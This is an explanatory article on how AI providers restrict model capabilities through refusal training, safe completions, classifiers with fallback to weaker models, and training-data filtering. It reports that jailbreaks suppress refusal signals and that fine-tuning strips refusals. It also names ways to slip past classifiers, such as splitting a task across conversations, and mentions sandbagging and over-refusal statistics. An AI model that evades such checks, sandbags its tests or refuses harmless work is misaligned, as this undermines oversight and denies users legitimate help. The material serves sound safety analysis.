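# Capability restrictions in deployed AI models: refusals, capability removal and provider incentives

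## What it means for a deployed model to lack a capability

A capability restriction is a measure that keeps users of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from getting it to do a particular task. Companies apply such restrictions mostly where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Finding a software flaw helps engineers fix it but also helps intruders exploit it, and vaccine development draws on some of the same virology as weapons development. A user who runs into a restriction sees only that the task did not get done. The model may have declined, a separate program may have blocked the request, or the model may never have developed the ability. These restrictions differ in who can undo them, how to test them and what drawbacks they have.

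### The model and the system around it

The models discussed here are mostly large language models. Each is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. Numbers called weights determine what the function computes, and developers set them through training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text and code while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of material, the developer trains the model to follow instructions, keep to a certain manner and refuse some requests. Post-training can also add abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques applied after the initial training.

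Members of the public usually use a deployed system rather than a model's weights directly. In that system, the provider has added other parts to the model: a prompt placed before the user's own words, classifiers (separate, usually smaller models that screen requests or answers and can block them), routing that picks which model replies, and rules about what each account may do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the core function and count prompts and content filters as background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because the account doesn't require a model to be an agent. A content filter therefore changes the conditions under which people use the model without removing any of its capabilities.

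Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware retrain the model or run it outside the provider's system. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That lag roughly limits how long a restriction on any single closed model can keep a capability out of reach.

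### One request, three ways to fail

Lisp is an old family of programming languages, much less widely used than mainstream ones. Suppose a provider wants its model not to write Lisp, and a user asks the model for a short Lisp function that reverses a list.

The model may refuse because the developer rewarded it during post-training for declining Lisp requests. It now answers them with an apology, but the ability to write the function may remain intact in its weights.

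The system may also intercept a request that the model would have fulfilled. If a user asks for a Lisp function, for example, a classifier may detect that the request involves Lisp and either return a notice or pass the request to a less capable model, which answers instead (a fallback).

A model may be unable to write Lisp because the developer removed Lisp from its training data. Asked for a Lisp program, it might produce code with plausible brackets that does not run. It might also apologise in much the same words as a model that can write Lisp but refuses.

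The Lisp case is partly based on a real experiment. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed Lisp from the general training data of an 800-million-parameter model, as a harmless stand-in for niche or proprietary code. Declining and interception occur side by side in commercial products. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes two replies that an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 might get when asking for a working demonstration of an already published software flaw. One is a system notice that the chat has been flagged. In the other, the model itself declines to write the exploit and offers defensive help. A security professional whom OpenAI had vetted got the working code for the same request, so neither reply reflected a missing ability.

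### Absence as a matter of effort

Behaviour alone, then, does not settle whether a capability is missing. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates *latent* capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by steering the model's internal activity, from *absent* ones, which take explicit training to acquire. This distinction is a good start, but some training adds almost nothing, so needing training does not show that a capability was absent. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) adjusted as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and one that had been fully fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples). It is hard to believe that adjusting a hundred parameters could teach a model a programming language, so the training must have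 brought out something that was already there.

A small example makes this less mysterious. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single worked example tells it which kind of answer the user wants, and its score on sums jumps, though it has learned no arithmetic. The example comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, who propose to measure the difference between eliciting and teaching in bits. They train a model on *n* examples in turn and record, before each update, the number of bits it would take to encode the right answer given the model's current predictions. They add these up and subtract *n* times the loss that the finished model still shows on fresh examples:

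EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, L_test is the remaining test loss, and EDL, the excess description length, is the information the weights absorbed that carries over to new cases. EDL is roughly zero for training on random labels, because nothing in them carries over. In the experiments in *Bits That Count* (2026), eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance, and a single example was sometimes enough for elicitation.

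The effort needed to elicit a capability can be measured, so it can be used to define when a model lacks one. A model lacks the capability to do a task at budget *B* if no elicitation within that budget raises its score above that of a comparable model that never trained on the task and gets the same budget. Elicitation covers everything done to bring out a model's best performance, from prompting to fine-tuning. The budget can be measured in dollars, working hours, tokens of training text or bits.

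The comparison is needed because a model that never trained on a task seldom scores zero. Roland and colleagues also trained models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving some topics out. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well. A model trained on *Alien Encounters* stories scored 0.99 on them. On *A Deadline or Time Limit*, a topic missing from its training, it still scored 0.65, because most of a story about a deadline is ordinary English and ordinary plot. Likewise, a model with no Lisp in its training data will know from other languages what a function and a list are, and a tester who expected total ignorance would wrongly conclude that the removal had failed. This carry-over seems to matter less as models grow, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models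 on the excluded material widened from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each excluded field. That was enough to mostly reverse the effect of an unlearning method, which tries to erase a skill after training, but models that had never trained on the material stayed weak. An adversary with more resources would recover more, and they expect partial recovery even from models whose training data was filtered. The claim that a model cannot write Lisp is therefore incomplete unless it states how much effort the restriction would withstand. The definition stops being useful when that effort is very large. Given enough Lisp, both the restricted model and the model it is compared with become competent, and the effort has gone into teaching the language, which no restriction on this one model could prevent.

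A claim that a model lacks a capability also has to specify what information the prompt may contain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, compared several models trained without documents about hazardous biology to an otherwise identical baseline. The filtered models answered questions on that material with near-chance accuracy, but came close to the baseline when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model that can't write Lisp might similarly come close to one that can if the prompt included a Lisp manual.

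The "no elicitation" part of the definition is the hardest to satisfy, since testers can only try the methods they know. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. A low score is also weak evidence if the model is sandbagging, or performing below its ability on the test. A finding that a model lacks a capability is therefore provisional, and its reliability depends on how well testers tried to elicit that capability.

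### Who can lift which restriction

The three cases differ in practice by who can reverse them. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a restriction.

| | The model declines | The system intercepts | The ability is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the restriction sits | In the weights, as trained behaviour | Outside the weights, in classifiers, routing and account rules | In the training data, which left the task out |
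| An ordinary user | Can sometimes lift it with a jailbreak | Can sometimes lift it with wording that the classifier misses | Cannot lift it, but can supply missing knowledge in the prompt |
| The provider | Can lift it with further training | Can lift it with a change of settings | Has to teach the task |
| A thief of the weights | Can lift it with modest fine-tuning | Has nothing to lift: the classifier stays behind | Has to teach the task |
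| Anyone, if the weights are public | Can lift it with modest fine-tuning | Can run the model without the classifier | Has to teach the task |
| Lifting it for vetted users only | Possible, with a second and more permissive version | Easy, account by account | Difficult without a second model or an added part |

Unlearning falls between refusal and the absence of a capability. It is meant to remove the capability, but when a little fine-tuning restores it, the result behaves more like a refusal.

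### One model for two markets

Providers have a financial reason to prefer restrictions they can reverse. Those with the strongest case for access to a risky capability, such as security firms, operators of critical infrastructure and biomedical researchers, are often willing to pay for it. To give them a full model and everyone else a filtered one, a provider would have to train and run both. Roland and colleagues regard separately trained models as the gold standard of access control, but prohibitively expensive at the scale of the leading developers. In their experiment with five combinations of abilities, filtering took five times the training compute of a single run.

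A reversible restriction avoids most of that expense. In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards for the public and looser ones for vetted defenders. It also added GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview, for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's own systems. The company described the Cyber version as trained mainly to be more permissive and said it was not meant to be significantly more capable. Anthropic has likewise released one underlying model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. A provider that finds its classifier blocking too much can also loosen it without a new pretraining run. OpenAI expects to widen access as its checks on identity and misuse improve.

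If a provider blocks the use of a capability instead of removing it, the capability remains in the weights, and anyone who steals them acquires it. Even without theft, the restriction is only as good as the classifier, the refusal training and the vetting of customers. Vetted accounts also become worth stealing, which is why OpenAI required phishing-resistant login protection for individual users of its most permissive models. A provider that relies on blocking also cannot publish the weights and keep the restriction.

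Two proposals would let a provider withhold knowledge from some users and give it to others. Roland and colleagues add a small module to the network for each sensitive field and steer most of what the model learns about that field into its module. The provider can then switch a module on for one customer and off for another. In tests, switching a module off left the model close to one that had never trained on the material, and training took roughly as much compute as training one ordinary model. They have tried this only on models of up to 5 billion parameters and do not yet know how post-training would affect the separation. Anyone who stole the complete weights would also get the modules. EleutherAI suggests filtering the training data for everyone and giving trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. That would keep the knowledge out of the weights, though a database can supply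 facts more readily than skill.

### Capability control as a goal of its own

Developers have usually treated capability restrictions as part of alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, a position paper by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (February 2026), argues for separating the two because alignment depends on context. An answer may be right in a classroom and wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. For the gravest cases, such as detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, the paper calls for a limit that holds in every context and under deliberate attack.

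Siddiqui and colleagues sort methods of controlling capabilities into three levels. Data-level control shapes what the model trains on. Learning-level control changes the weights or internal activity, and includes both refusal training and unlearning. System-level control puts filters, monitors and permissions around the finished model. These levels do not correspond exactly to the three ways a Lisp request can fail, because the learning level includes both methods that hide a skill and methods that try to erase it. They call these suppression and removal, stress the difference, and concede that many methods meant to remove a skill only suppress it. Since each level has its own weakness, they recommend using all three together. For open-weight models, they trust data-level control most.

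Another conjecture is that most of the performance loss from alignment training comes from capability control. The evidence offered is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal shows that safety training misfires, but not what share of the loss over-refusal accounts for.

Siddiqui and colleagues consider the objection that a fully aligned model would not need capability control, because it would decline whatever it ought to decline. They reply that a backstop is still necessary because clever framing defeats context-sensitive judgement. This is persuasive for existing models but weaker for a fully aligned one, which would presumably see through the framing. The dispute is also partly about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that go by that name: doing the task reliably,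 avoiding harm to society, and not taking control from humans. The second covers malicious use, so anyone who means that by alignment is already including capability control in it.

Whatever terms are used, the distinction still makes sense as engineering, because training a model on values does not produce a classifier or an account rule. But the term "absolute limit" does not describe well what providers now sell. When OpenAI provides an exploit to a vetted defender but not to anyone else, that limit also depends on context, because it depends on who is asking.

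## Training a model to refuse

A pretrained model has not yet been trained to refuse. Given a request for malware, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which might be an answer, a list of similar requests or a forum reply. Developers add refusals in post-training, usually in two stages. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards some more than others. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI has changed both stages, and why it moved away from training models to either answer or refuse.

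### From examples to rewards

The provider that does not want its model to write Lisp could start by collecting requests for Lisp code and pairing each with a short refusal. It would mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers, since a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of each example answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a product over its tokens:

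P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sums this probability over a list of stock refusals to measure how likely a model is to refuse a given prompt. Most entries are opening phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm not able". Refusal training should raise the sum for Lisp requests and leave it near zero for everything else.

Written examples cover only a few of the ways in which people might ask for Lisp. Preference training lets the developer score answers that nobody wrote in advance. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices a separate reward model learns to give any answer a score. If the graders prefer refusals to Lisp requests and working code for Python requests, the scores will follow. The developer then adjusts the weights to maximise

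J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

θ stands for the weights, and π_θ is the model in training, expressed as a probability distribution over answers. The reward r(x, y) is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and E is the average over prompts from the training set and answers the model produces. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the copy's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), optimises the same objective using the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

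This objective treats a refusal like any other answer and favors it only if it scores higher, so the result depends heavily on who or what does the scoring. Yuan and colleagues mention two ways to rely less on human graders: having a model write the critiques, and breaking a content policy into clauses that a program can check one by one.

### Reasoning over a written policy

A model trained this way has to infer the policy from thousands of scored answers. With deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, the model learns from the policy's text. The developer sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, each with a written specification of what a safe answer may contain. A reasoning model receives each prompt with its category's specification and an instruction to consult it, then writes out a chain of thought before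 answering. A second model, which also has the specification, removes examples with unsafe answers. The developer then deletes the specification from the prompts in the remaining examples and fine-tunes on them.

Because of that deletion, the model is trained on the request without the policy, followed by reasoning that cites the policy, so it learns to recall and apply the policy when nobody supplies it. Our Lisp provider could write a policy that allows explaining what Lisp is and forbids only working code, without having to find examples for every case in between.

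In its original form, deliberative alignment still ended in a decision to comply or refuse, which depended heavily on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but gave a one-line refusal to the one that opens by asking how to light the material. Any danger from the information would be the same in both cases.

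### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's answer, which it built into GPT-5 in August 2025, was to judge what the model writes instead of what the user seems to want. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that keeps to general, non-operational guidance, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response *i* to a safety-related prompt gets the reward

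rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

where sᵢ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and hᵢ, also between 0 and 1, scores helpfulness. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal well and offering something safe that serves the user's purpose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s). A full set of dangerous instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare apology with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while general guidance with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Among answers that fully comply with the policy, the reward therefore favors the most useful one. But an answer that gives slightly too much away, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, gets 0.72, which is more than the compliant guidance gets. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to policy, but this formula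 only reduces the reward for small violations.

The rules for illicit behaviour changed along with the reward. Under the old rules, the model refused any prompt that resembled a request for instructions. The test is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model may now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

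To test the method, the company trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 with o3. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. Between the two versions, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on other prompts about the same, apart from a small loss on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale always gives a hard refusal the lowest mark.

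Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy provide a better check. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The main gain was in helpfulness, with little or no loss of safety. GPT-5 beat o3 by larger margins, including 9 percentage points in safety on dual-use prompts, but these two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

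GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of later work by other researchers that also trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only what the model says when it refuses, not which requests it refuses.

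### What changes inside the model, and what stays

None of these methods gives the model a reason to forget anything. The preference objective has a known ideal solution, which shows why:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the earlier model refused Lisp requests 1% of the time, a refusal gets a reward of 1, any Lisp program gets 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for refusing is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model refuses more than 99.5% of the time. All Lisp programs become rarer by the same proportion, so the model still favors working programs over broken ones by the same ratio, and its knowledge of Lisp consists of that preference. Real training only approximates this solution and may unintentionally disturb some knowledge.

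Because a model may refuse to do things it is able to do, developers test dangerous skills on helpful-only models, which have little or no refusal training. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version reached a median score of 29.5 out of 32 in a simulated campaign to suppress votes. The fully trained version refused to take part.

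Two findings from 2024 suggested that refusal training changes little in a model. The first was that safety behaviour depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that begins with an apology readily continues as a refusal, but the training has less influence on a reply that begins some other way. The second, by Arditi and colleagues, was that refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A direction is one fixed pattern across thousands of these numbers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes this direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal across the models that Arditi and colleagues studied.

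In 2025, researchers found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) traced the two signals through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small open-weight models. The signals are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones, and the same pattern appeared across five model families. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. If so, training on more examples of harmful requests would not help much against these jailbreaks, because the failure occurs after the model has recognized the harm.

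Researchers still disagree about how many directions refusal involves. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals, from unanswerable questions to hate speech, and argues for more than one direction, though the sets share many of the same internal features. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) places the decision in a bottleneck of roughly 8 to 15 dimensions in four architectures. In one of them, OLMo, the direction for refusing showed no detectable link to the direction for judging whether something is morally wrong. A model can therefore reason well about ethics in conversation but use little of that reasoning when deciding whether to refuse. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, and the largest commercial ones may differ.

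Since a little retraining can remove refusals, a developer that publishes a model's weights should assess the risks as if the refusals were absent. Refusals still limit what ordinary users get from the unmodified model, but they offer little protection against someone determined to misuse it.

### Two kinds of error

Refusal training fails when the model helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives a standard example of over-refusal: a model declines to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* because of the word "kill". Testers need to measure both kinds of failure, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that used only harmful prompts.

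If a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones stays fixed, training it to answer fewer harmful requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones, and vice versa. Improving that ability can reduce both errors, and so can a better choice of responses, which is the argument for safe completions. A developer can also include both errors in the training signal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does this by scoring answers to harmless prompts partly on their quality and partly on whether a judge model detects a refusal.

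The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) reports both rates from single-turn tests, in which the model answers a single request. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A response to a harmful prompt counts as harmless if it does not facilitate the harm. Mythos 5 ran without the classifiers that accompany Fable 5, so its results reflect the model's own training. The table adds two later models from the Fable 5.1 card. "API" means direct access for developers, here with no system prompt, and "app" means Anthropic's consumer service, which adds its own instructions before the user's message.

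| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Opus 4.8, API | 97.46% | 0.35% |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, app | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Compared with Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 gave about 37 more harmful responses per 10,000 harmful prompts and 32 fewer refusals per 10,000 benign ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the drop in refusals affects far more requests than the rise in harmful responses. If a service received a million benign requests on sensitive subjects and a thousand harmful ones, Mythos 5 would wrongly refuse 300 of the benign requests, compared with 3,500 for Opus 4.8, and would assist with about four more of the harmful ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what those four requests are for. The comparison is slightly uneven because the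 Opus figure averages runs with and without visible reasoning, while Mythos 5 always reasons.

Adding the app's instructions to Fable 5.1 made it both safer and more likely to refuse, which shows the trade-off within one set of weights. Its lower score on the API came mostly from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to give an injection dose and then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on both measures, so the balance the developer chose does not explain all the differences between models.

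The trade-off was larger in agentic coding. Anthropic gave models the tools of Claude Code, its programming agent, and ran each of 122 cybersecurity requests ten times. Half of the requests were malicious and half were legitimate or dual-use. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of the malicious requests and completed 99.64% of the rest, while Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% and completed 94.84%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

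### What the prompt sets miss

An over-refusal rate of 0.03% measures how a model handles a particular set of single questions. Results can be much worse in longer conversations. On single requests touching on suicide and self-harm, 99.67% of Mythos 5's responses were harmless, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 54% of whole conversations on the subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. The second test is stricter, because one poor reply fails the whole conversation, but it is relevant because people in distress tend to send more than one message. Fable 5 scored 58% on the same conversations, and 96% with the app's instructions.

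Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's benign test counts prompts that the model declined to engage with, so an evasive or diluted answer may not count as a refusal. On a separate test of political even-handedness, Mythos 5 refused 5.1% of prompts. Anthropic found that most of Fable 5's refusals on that test were partial, such as a short outline with counterarguments in place of a one-sided essay. Automatic graders can also miss refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, usually reported less over-refusal in fine-tuned models than a simple search for refusal phrases did. The classifier checks only whether a response is safe, so it can miss needless refusals, which are safe.

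Researchers disagree about which refusals are mistakes. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts any refusal of a benign task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, as an over-refusal, even if the text to be processed is harmful. By that standard, refusing to translate a weapons manual is a mistake, and few safety teams would agree. Results for text also may not carry over to speech. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, the average over-refusal rate was 66.20% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.80% for Qwen3-Omni. The rates fell when the models also received a written description of the background.

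Public over-refusal tests for text have also lost some of their value. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan gave six models 7,664 mostly harmless prompts from ten public collections in August 2026. The models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The classic over-refusal collections were nearly saturated, so a good score on them is now little evidence of how a model handles less obvious cases. Refusals also varied between tries. When Jordan repeated the refused prompts four times, leaving out the openly harmful ones, each model refused between 9 and 144 of them on some tries but not on others.

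A newer set of 60 questions gave less favorable results than the system cards. Each question asks for an opinion on which institution of a given type deserves a particular criticism. When asked each question directly ten times, GPT-5.6 sol complied 58.8% of the time, Opus 5 29.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7%. These figures do not rank the developers fairly, because Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once, and partial answers counted as failures. Some people would also defend a model's refusal to single out an institution. Even so, Opus 5's result contrasts with Anthropic's own test, in which it refused only 0.09% of benign prompts.

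## Classifiers that block requests or pass them to a weaker model

A classifier checks each exchange from outside the model, whereas refusal training leaves the model itself to decide whether to comply. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. It initially limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Because the two share the same weights, anything Mythos 5 will do that Fable 5 won't is due to the software around the model.

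Passing requests to a weaker model can greatly reduce the capability available to users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a test in which models try to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answered for Fable 5 when a classifier flagged a request, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its cybersecurity scores because the classifiers flagged these tests so consistently that a Fable 5 user would get roughly the capability of Opus 4.8.

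### One request through Fable 5

Suppose a programmer pastes a crash report into the Claude app and asks Fable 5 for code that uses the bug to take over the program. As the model processes the request, a probe reads its activations. A probe is a small detector, and in its simplest form it computes a weighted sum:

s = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that developers fit to examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds little computation, and Anthropic runs its probe on all traffic.

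If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable 5 answers. Otherwise, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, which is a separate language model, and uses both results to determine whether to block the request. Both classifiers should flag a request for an exploit. The app then reruns the request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation and tells the user that it switched models and which one answered. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the programmer may still not get an answer.

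The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered details from earlier chats, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A programmer's harmless question about a project can therefore set off a block if one file contains attack code. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, which may trigger the same block because the flagged text is still there.

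Some misuse becomes apparent only partway through a task. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. The early steps, such as building the program and reading its source, presumably look much like debugging. An attacker could also spread a task over many separate conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. Partly for that reason, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on these models for 30 days. It has since exempted some business customers and is building a version of the monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own storage.

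### A block in one place, a fallback in another

When a classifier flags a request, the effect depends on how the person reaches the model. In the apps, fallback to a weaker model is on by default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model manually. Developers using Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up. The API returns a stop reason in place of an answer, with HTTP status code 200, the standard code for success, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat a blocked request as a completed one.

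Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable. This is probably right for ordinary users, and it lets a provider be stricter, because users tolerate a false alarm more easily when they get a somewhat worse answer than when they get none. But a fallback works only if the provider keeps a second model running that is good enough to be useful and too weak to be dangerous. Fallbacks also make results uneven in long tasks, where a different model may take over halfway through.

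Scores on benchmarks that weren't designed to be dangerous give a rough idea of how much the safeguards interfere with ordinary technical work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model, so interventions by the safeguards probably explain most of the five-point gap. On a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable no credit for any task on which the safeguards intervened.

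### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier needs a definition of what to catch. Anthropic writes its definition as a "constitution", a set of rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, and generates training examples from those rules. Even the simple Lisp policy described earlier, which forbids working code but allows explanations, would soon run into hard cases. For example, it would need another rule for requests for help with the settings file of the text editor Emacs, which is written in a dialect of Lisp.

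To train its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic first took exchanges that broke the rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Over several rounds, automated attackers then generated new attempts, which Anthropic added to the training data. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those would let someone cause harm on a large scale.

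After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should tell apart. "Dual use" means that the work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
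| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
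| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is a false alarm |

Requests in the high-risk category are the hardest to classify, because the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A hired security tester and an attacker may both ask how to move from one computer on a network to the next. Anthropic concedes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Even the prohibited list includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether antivirus software can be evaded. Anthropic prohibits it because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

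Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, but saw a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. This distinction makes sense for limiting harm, since blocking one model does little if many others can find the same flaws, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. Nobody can tell from a request to search some code whether other models could find the flaws in it, and the answer changes as competitors release better models.

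The published categories describe how the classifiers are intended to work, which doesn't always match practice. Studying malware is on the benign list, but Anthropic's later help page *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns users of the company's generally available models that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

### The safety margin and the arithmetic of rare harm

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the system blocks because the developer deliberately set the threshold low. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe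 to get through.

An illustrative calculation shows why so many of the blocked requests are harmless. The numbers are invented. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- harmful requests blocked: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- harmless requests blocked: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

If 100 in every million requests are harmful, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests, just under 1% of the requests it blocks will be harmful, because harmless requests are so much more common. Lowering the classifier's threshold would reduce that share further. If a lower threshold caught 99.9% of harmful requests but flagged 3% of harmless ones, the system would block about one more harmful request per million and some 20,000 more harmless ones. Blocking those harmless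 requests could be worthwhile to prevent a pandemic, but probably not to prevent a defaced website.

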